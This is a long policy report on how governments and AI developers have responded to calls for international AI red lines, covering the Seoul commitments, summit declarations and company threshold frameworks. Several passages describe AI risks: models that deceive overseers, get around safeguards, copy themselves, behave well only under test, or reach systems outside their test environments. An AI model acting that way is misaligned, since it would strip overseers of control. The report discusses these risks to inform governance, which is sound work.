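# How Governments and Developers Have Responded to Calls for International AI Red Lines

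## What governments were asked to agree, and what counts as a response

An AI red line is a limit on what an artificial intelligence system may do, or on what people may use it for, that applies regardless of the benefits of crossing it. For example, a red line could forbid AI systems from helping anyone make a biological weapon, or forbid people from letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The model for such rules is arms control treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines outright. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have pressed governments to agree on similar prohibitions for AI, and in September 2025 a campaign called on them to do so by the end of 2026. Governments and AI companies have responded in many ways, but as of early December 2026 none of the responses was a binding agreement on red lines.

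### The request and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opened on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. It took up a demand that scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had made eighteen months earlier in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines were operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not specify what the lines should be. The two civil society groups that organised the call, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples ranging from self-replicating systems to AI that passes for a human, but say that the campaign endorses no specific line and that the definitions must come from "scientific-diplomatic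 dialogues". More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch. By July 2026 the organisers counted over 300 people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

The call sets a clear deadline but is less clear about what had to exist by then. The signatories' text does not use the word "binding". CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, uses it in the headline of its summary, *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, while the launch article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes the goal as a "political agreement". In the questions and answers on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site, the organisers suggest two possible outcomes for the end of 2026: a General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement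 by ministers from willing states that opens talks on a binding treaty. The treaty would come later, with a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

Government responses can be judged by two standards. The demanding one requires red lines to be working and enforced by the end of 2026, while the modest one requires a formal start to negotiations. Faulting governments only for not having signed a treaty by then holds them to more than the organisers proposed. Even the modest standard requires states to name some lines, or at least to commit to negotiating them.

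### What separates a red line from other rules

Thresholds, transparency duties and general principles often pass for red lines. Applied to a single danger, biological weapons, the four look like this:

| Kind of rule | Example | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | No AI system may help anyone make a biological weapon. | Any such help from a system |
| Intolerable-risk threshold | If a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, add adequate safeguards before release. | Release without adequate safeguards |
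| Transparency duty | Test for biological risk and report the result. | Failure to test or to report |
| General principle | AI should be safe and benefit humanity. | Unclear |

The threshold is the easiest to mistake for a red line. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, AI companies promised to identify the level at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A threshold therefore permits a severe risk that is adequately mitigated, while a red line does not. If a developer installs safeguards that everyone considers adequate, and the released model later helps a weapons maker anyway, the developer has kept to its threshold but the system has crossed the red line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the contrast to the weapons treaties, which treat certain risks as a matter for prohibition rather than "managed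 mitigation". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a detailed guide to setting thresholds, states that it does not draw red lines. In practice, however, a threshold works as a prohibition for as long as nobody knows how to build the safeguards it requires.

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk, capability and compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year,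 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) nearly that reliably. The paper therefore advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which specify abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt, and to use risk estimates to help set them. Compute is an even cruder proxy, but it is useful for identifying models that need closer examination.

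Transparency duties let the developer decide whether to release a model. A company can find a serious danger in testing, publish the finding, release the model anyway and still comply. Jackson and colleagues describe recent laws in California and New York as steps toward "enforceable red lines". That seems generous, because by their own account the laws require developers to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans and report incidents, and none of those duties forbids a model. General principles require even less. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments reaffirmed their interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", but no test could show that a particular system had violated that statement.

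A prohibition can also be too vague to use. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), written by members of one of its expert councils, proposes that a good one should have three properties. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply in the same way everywhere. Help with weapons of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable but hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the intentions and knowledge of the person asking. An explanation of how to culture bacteria may help one reader with homework and give another a missing step in making a weapon. Self-replication is easier to define because it consists of identifiable actions. For the hard cases, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends marking out what is clearly acceptable and what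 is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This work is slow and can begin only after governments have chosen which red lines to work on.

### The forms an answer can take

A treaty is the strongest form of agreement, and is what "binding agreement" means here. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, an instrument is a treaty if states or international organisations conclude it in writing, under international law, with the intention of creating legal rights and duties. An instrument's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration is not, and states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are taking on no obligation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one treaty among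 the main international instruments on AI, a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and classes the rest as soft law. That convention was not yet in force in March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026).

All 193 member states can vote on UN General Assembly resolutions, and none has a veto. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) describes the Assembly's decisions as generally non-binding but politically and morally weighty. A political declaration is a statement that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal obligation. Governments may choose this form from the start, not only after treaty talks fail. In Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), prepared for the UN's International Law Commission, dozens of governments observe that such texts are multiplying, and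 many want to protect their flexibility. That flexibility may suit a technology that changes within months, but a state that ignores the text breaks no law.

A government can pass domestic law without waiting for rivals, and that law binds the companies within its reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The study excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

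Company policies have the least legal force, though they can be the most specific. The developer writes the policy, interprets it and can rewrite it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an agreement that would "build upon and enforce" voluntary corporate commitments. On that reading, a company's promise can be the basis for a response, but it counts as one only when a government makes it enforceable.

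### Four questions to ask of any response

Legal form alone does not determine the value of a response, because a treaty can lack substance and a company policy can stop a product. A response is better assessed by asking who sets the red line, what it covers, who decides whether it has been breached, and what happens after a breach.

Companies, governments and scientists have all offered to decide where the red lines should be. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice, because setting an acceptable level of risk means weighing harms to the public against benefits. Developers know their models better, but they also profit from a higher limit on acceptable risk.

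Proposed red lines mainly divide into those on uses, such as a ban on mass surveillance, which restrict the people who deploy a system, and those on behaviours, such as a ban on self-replication, which restrict the system itself even when a user has asked for the behaviour. The organisers of the Global Call report that the same six areas of danger came up independently at every workshop they held: CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That probably overstates the agreement, and people seem to agree on the topics well before they agree on the prohibitions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, adds critical infrastructure and human rights to the list and warns that the specific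 red lines under discussion did not represent full consensus.

What a red line covers affects who can judge a breach. Schwab and colleagues point out that a ban on a capability requires tests before release, a ban on a use requires policing of conduct, and a ban on an outcome requires incident reports and liability. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". The organisers of the Global Call want national regulators to license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance. Participants at the London meeting doubted that current tools were adequate for this. A model may behave well under test and pursue other goals elsewhere, and governments may claim exemptions for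 national security.

Licensing and certification enforce red lines in advance by keeping a system off the market until its developer has made a case for its safety, while fines and liability punish breaches afterwards. According to the World Economic Forum paper, penalties are likely to be the main way to enforce limits on forbidden uses, as with other limits on human conduct, but forbidden behaviours also call for design requirements. A fine is of little use after irreversible harm, such as an epidemic.

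The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the campaign's precedents, answers all four questions. States drew the line, and it covers a whole class of weapon. A standing organisation carries out inspections, and serious breaches can go to the UN Security Council. Under that system, states have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Inspectors can count and weigh shells, but nobody has an equally simple test for what an AI model might help someone do.

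### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

Four AI summits gave governments regular occasions to respond, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records what each produced.

- November 2023: The first summit meets at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom.
- March 2024: Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing propose a list of red lines.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on safe AI systems.
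- May 2024: Companies and governments at the Seoul summit promise to define thresholds for severe risk.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- November 2024: The US and Chinese presidents agree that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: The United States and the United Kingdom decline to join the Paris summit declaration.
- August 2025: The General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
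- 22 September 2025: The Global Call for AI Red Lines opens.
- February 2026: More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorse the New Delhi Declaration.
- By July 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed guardrails on AI at a summit.
- September 2026: Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).
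- Late September 2026: Company heads sign a "morally binding" accord, the subject of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: The French presidency publishes the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: UN Secretary-General António Guterres asks states for a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).
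- 31 December 2026: The Global Call's deadline falls.

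## The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Two texts about severe AI risk came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement that they also planned to identify thresholds. People often call both texts "the Seoul commitments". Most of the companies have published the kind of framework they promised, but the governments have not agreed on a threshold.

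### What the companies signed

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's press release of 22 May, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, called it "a world first" that companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe had signed the same text. Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government last added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, had still not signed in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute,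 a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks.

The companies' main commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses, each of which leaves something important for the company to decide.

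Under clause I, companies assess the risks of a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company therefore decides whether anyone examines a model that is still in training, although thieves could steal it and staff could already be using it at that stage. To fill this gap, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes disclosures that the Seoul text does not list, such as where the computing clusters are and who owns them, what security the developer has in place, and how many weeks its evaluators will have for testing.

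Under Clause II, each company sets its own risk thresholds. It chooses which dangers to cover, how much risk is intolerable and what to measure, which can be a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the strength of safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The company should explain its choices and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters, "as appropriate". A foreign government whose citizens use an American model therefore has no particular claim to be consulted. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that there was no common, precise definition of the thresholds.

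Clause II makes one link to existing prohibitions by saying that a company's thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The signatories' home governments all belong to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, so a threshold that tolerated serious help with such weapons would be hard to defend. If governments ever signed a treaty on AI red lines, the same sentence would apply it to the companies' policies without any change to the commitments.

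Clause III commits companies to describing how they will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or preventing theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It sets no minimum strength for any safeguard.

Clause IV is the closest the text comes to a red line. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue to develop and deploy it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can achieve that. The clause makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue development. However, the same company sets the threshold, estimates the risk and judges the safeguards. The opening paragraph also allows signatories to change their approach to any of the eight clauses if they publish the change and their reasons, so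 a company can raise a threshold and still comply with the wording.

The remaining clauses concern effort and openness. Clause V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, but sets no sum or target. Clause VI commits them to follow the first five clauses and to assign responsibilities and resources internally, so they are accountable to their own management. Clause VII commits them to public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit", which each company judges for itself. Companies should also give their home governments more detailed information, again "as appropriate". Practice therefore varies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, while Google's policy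 is that it "aims" to share information with authorities when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Under Clause VIII, companies commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and their compliance. A company could therefore satisfy the clause by stating that no outsiders take part.

A definition at the end of the text limits the commitments to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that they don't apply to it. Another definition sets a sensible standard for thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But the text doesn't name anyone outside the company to make that assessment, and it sets no penalty for a breach. A company that breaks its commitments risks only damage to its reputation and possibly a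 response from legislators.

### What the ministers signed

The signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join the agreement. The Chinese company Zhipu had promised the day before to consult its home government on thresholds as appropriate, but China was not part of the other governments' plan to identify them.

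The ministers described two ways a model could pose a severe risk. It could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The statement does not mention cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. But the 27 governments that agreed to it, including the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, accepted that loss of control over an AI system was a severe risk worth defining.

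The governments committed to only modest action. They recognised their role in setting up frameworks for managing risks within their own jurisdictions and in promoting credible outside evaluations. They expected their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to share methods and work on testing guidelines. They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This did not commit them to adopting any thresholds.

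Public descriptions of the agreement were firmer. The UK government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* went further in its headline. That headline overstated even the plan, under which companies would decide when a severe risk becomes intolerable. Ministers intended only to identify when a risk would be severe without safeguards. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, described the arrangement similarly, saying that companies would establish the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would set "thresholds where risks become severe".

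At Seoul, governments took on largely scientific questions, such as whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen. They left developers to decide how much of that risk the public should bear, which is a political question. Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate judges of that question.

### How many companies delivered

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) put the total at twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the list itself, showed where each of the twenty signatories stood:

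| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published anything.

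Full frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies are a respectable result for a voluntary promise, but that count doesn't measure the frameworks' quality. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen on each component of the pledge and concluded that ten, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short. Six companies received an F, very possibly the six in the first row of the table that had no full framework. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Vague thresholds are a serious shortcoming because they fail the pledge's own test that someone should be able to tell when a model has crossed them.

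The count then stopped rising. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still put it at twelve out of twenty. The Future of Life Institute checked seven of the signatories using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that five had frameworks and two, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), did not. Unless one of the smaller signatories has published a framework since, the total in late 2026 remains twelve, almost two years after the deadline.

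It is also easier to count published frameworks than to measure whether companies follow them. The *Second key update* (2025) to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments, says on the Australian government's website that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed". The Future of Life Institute classed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It based Anthropic's rating on the company's own survey response.

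A bigger problem emerged in 2026, when the institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The opening paragraph of the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach, and these companies published their changes. But clause IV's promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be managed has no condition about competitors, and it is difficult to see how a company could add one and still keep the promise.

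The reviewers are not neutral, which is a reason to discount their grades somewhat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action and that several of its panellists share its fears. This matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

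Mistral, which has published no framework and received the lowest score, objected to the institute's whole approach. It releases its models with open weights, so customers can download and modify them, and it told Axios that these customers can add the safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. That criticism also applies to the Seoul model, since clause II lets the developer decide what risk is tolerable. But it does not excuse Mistral from a promise it signed. Open weights make the promise more important, because a developer that discovers a danger after release cannot recall the copies.

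### What later summits did with thresholds

The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but participants from more than 100 countries discussed a much wider agenda there. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and cooperation, and it covers only civil uses. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but it sets no thresholds and does not take up the proposals that the ministers had planned. China, which was not on the Seoul list, endorsed the statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

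A year later the subject had disappeared. In New Delhi, 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration does not contain the words "threshold" or "risk", but "voluntary" appears ten times. On safety, the endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation. The summit texts attracted more signatories as they became less substantive, and it seems unlikely that 87 governments would have endorsed one with thresholds.

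The Seoul governments have not produced joint thresholds since. Some jurisdictions have passed laws on severe AI risks, but each did so for its own territory. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which Government.nl published, nine governments and nine companies cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork and promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. A larger group had promised much the same work in Seoul two and a half years earlier. Only five of the nine governments had signed the 2024 ministerial statement.

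Meanwhile, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took up biological risk, one of the dangers that the ministers had named. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) draws on discussions among member firms and biosafety experts about how to set and test thresholds for that risk. This is useful technical work, close to what the ministers had planned to do with companies, except that companies convened the discussion.

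### A step toward shared limits, or a transfer to companies

Many people at the time saw Seoul as a beginning. According to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledges but said that regulation would have to back them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which advocates red lines, lists both Seoul texts among early multilateral examples but acknowledges that such efforts are often voluntary and weakly enforced.

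There is evidence for this view. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, but the other nine companies published theirs afterwards, several of them in the days around the Paris deadline. Some would probably have done so anyway, but the timing suggests that a public promise to governments, with a deadline, had an effect. The commitments also established that a developer should say in advance what would make it stop, so watchdogs could grade those statements and legislators could copy the requirement. The sentence about international agreements in clause II leaves room for real red lines if states ever agree on any.

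The weakness of this argument is the word "shared". Suppose that two developers each find that their new model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. One has set its threshold at help for novices, so it must add safeguards or stop. The other has set its threshold at help in creating new pathogens, so it can release the model as it is. Both have kept their Seoul commitments, but the public still faces the danger. Common thresholds set by governments would have prevented this, but that part of the plan failed.

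The view that Seoul moved the task to companies fits the record better. Developers had to deliver a defined product by a deadline, and most did. Governments set themselves a goal, missed it, and by New Delhi were endorsing industry-led measures. The same pattern has continued at national level. In September 2026, six developers agreed with the White House on a plan for independent audits and internal controls. Duball took this as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December, several leading developers signed ten principles that a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

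It would be unfair to say that governments planned this from the start. The ministers wrote that identifying thresholds was partly their job, and nothing in the company text stopped them. Evaluation science was also immature in 2024, and a threshold that nobody can measure is of little use. But these reasons explain a delay better than the subject's disappearance from the summit texts.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in 2026 that they endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three say that developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that each could verify. None has specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide. In 2024, companies promised to stop alone if they had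 to, so governments did not need to agree on when everyone should stop. The companies' new condition requires such an agreement, and governments have not made one.

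## Developers' threshold policies as a substitute for red lines

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are more detailed than anything governments have agreed on. The better ones specify a dangerous ability, a test for it and the safeguards it requires. If companies reliably kept to these frameworks, governments would have less need to negotiate red lines. Two cases from 2026 offer some evidence on whether companies do. Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds, under a policy that no longer required it to stop. OpenAI twice halted training after models had reached systems outside their test environments.

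### How a framework works

A framework has five steps, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates for biological weapons. First, the developer defines a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

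Staff then test new models for that ability. A model can do badly because testers prompted it poorly, so they have to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. METR compared twelve company policies and found provisions on elicitation in only seven. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its early evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques and that one round had finished three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

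A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. For its biological weapons threshold, Anthropic screens requests and answers with separate models called classifiers, rewards outsiders who find ways around them, and uses controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

The developer must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. If they aren't, it can hold the model back or stop training. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, but not in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

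All twelve policies explained how the company would update them, but fewer set a condition for stopping. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and some revisions loosened the requirements. In May 2025, the company stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model.

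### Six frameworks compared

Developers disagree about where to set thresholds and even about what to measure. The table gives one example from each of six frameworks, with the date of the version it comes from.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | Maintain or improve existing protections |
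| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Add safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with CBRN weapons for actors with low to medium resources, adding to expected harm on a severe scale | Add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk | Stop development |
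| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to at least one in 20 restricted queries, such as those on biological weapons | Improve safeguards before deployment |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | A "red line" for intolerable risk, with a "yellow line" below it as an early warning | Add controls at yellow; suspend development or deployment at red |

xAI's threshold measures how often a model answers, not what it knows. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes if it refuses often enough, so xAI's test depends on nobody finding a way to stop it refusing. Meta's threshold is stricter in one respect, because it leads to a halt in development, but a model reaches it only after the company has concluded that no mitigation would work.

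The Chinese framework comes from a state-backed laboratory and a Beijing AI safety consultancy. Its vocabulary is the closest to the campaigners', and its two levels give developers time to prepare before they have to stop. However, the framework is only a recommendation to developers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also provides earlier warning by adding "tracked" levels below its "critical capability levels" in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the change but calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the framework for relying on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

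### Clauses that soften the line

Several developers have made their limits depend on what competitors do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

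The word "uniquely" has a similar effect in Meta's threshold. Suppose a competitor releases a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A Meta model with the same ability would no longer uniquely enable an attack with that pathogen, so it may fall below the threshold without any change in the model. OpenAI could also consider reducing its safeguards. The public would then face three dangerous models instead of one, even though both companies had followed their policies.

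The argument for such clauses is reasonable. Withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm, and a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence over the industry. But one of two similar models may be more dangerous because it is cheaper, easier to use or better at correcting mistakes. A red line is also meant to apply even after someone else has crossed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bars its members from making nerve gas even if a neighbouring country has it.

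Anthropic's policy also has competitor clauses, but they work in the opposite direction. In an appendix, the company commits to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This gives rivals some reason to cooperate, provided someone can check what they are doing.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closer to a red line. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

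Anthropic replaced its threshold policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

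That reasoning may be right, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected safety and competition to conflict, which is exactly when an unconditional promise would have mattered. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do without a policy.

Anthropic offered more disclosure in return. It now publishes risk reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals. It describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the risks, but they have less assurance about what the company will do if those risks are too high.

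### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The new policy had its first major test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could cause all the other dangerous abilities to develop very quickly. A developer meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

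For acceleration to count as "dramatic", Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

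Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding standard than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to produce a doubling. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally to improving algorithms, and the computing power for experiments is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. After accounting for easy discoveries running out, she estimated roughly ten times.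 She called this very uncertain, but Anthropic employees had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

#### Who thought the threshold had been met, and when

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to both versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from the confidential one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned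 toward thinking they had not.

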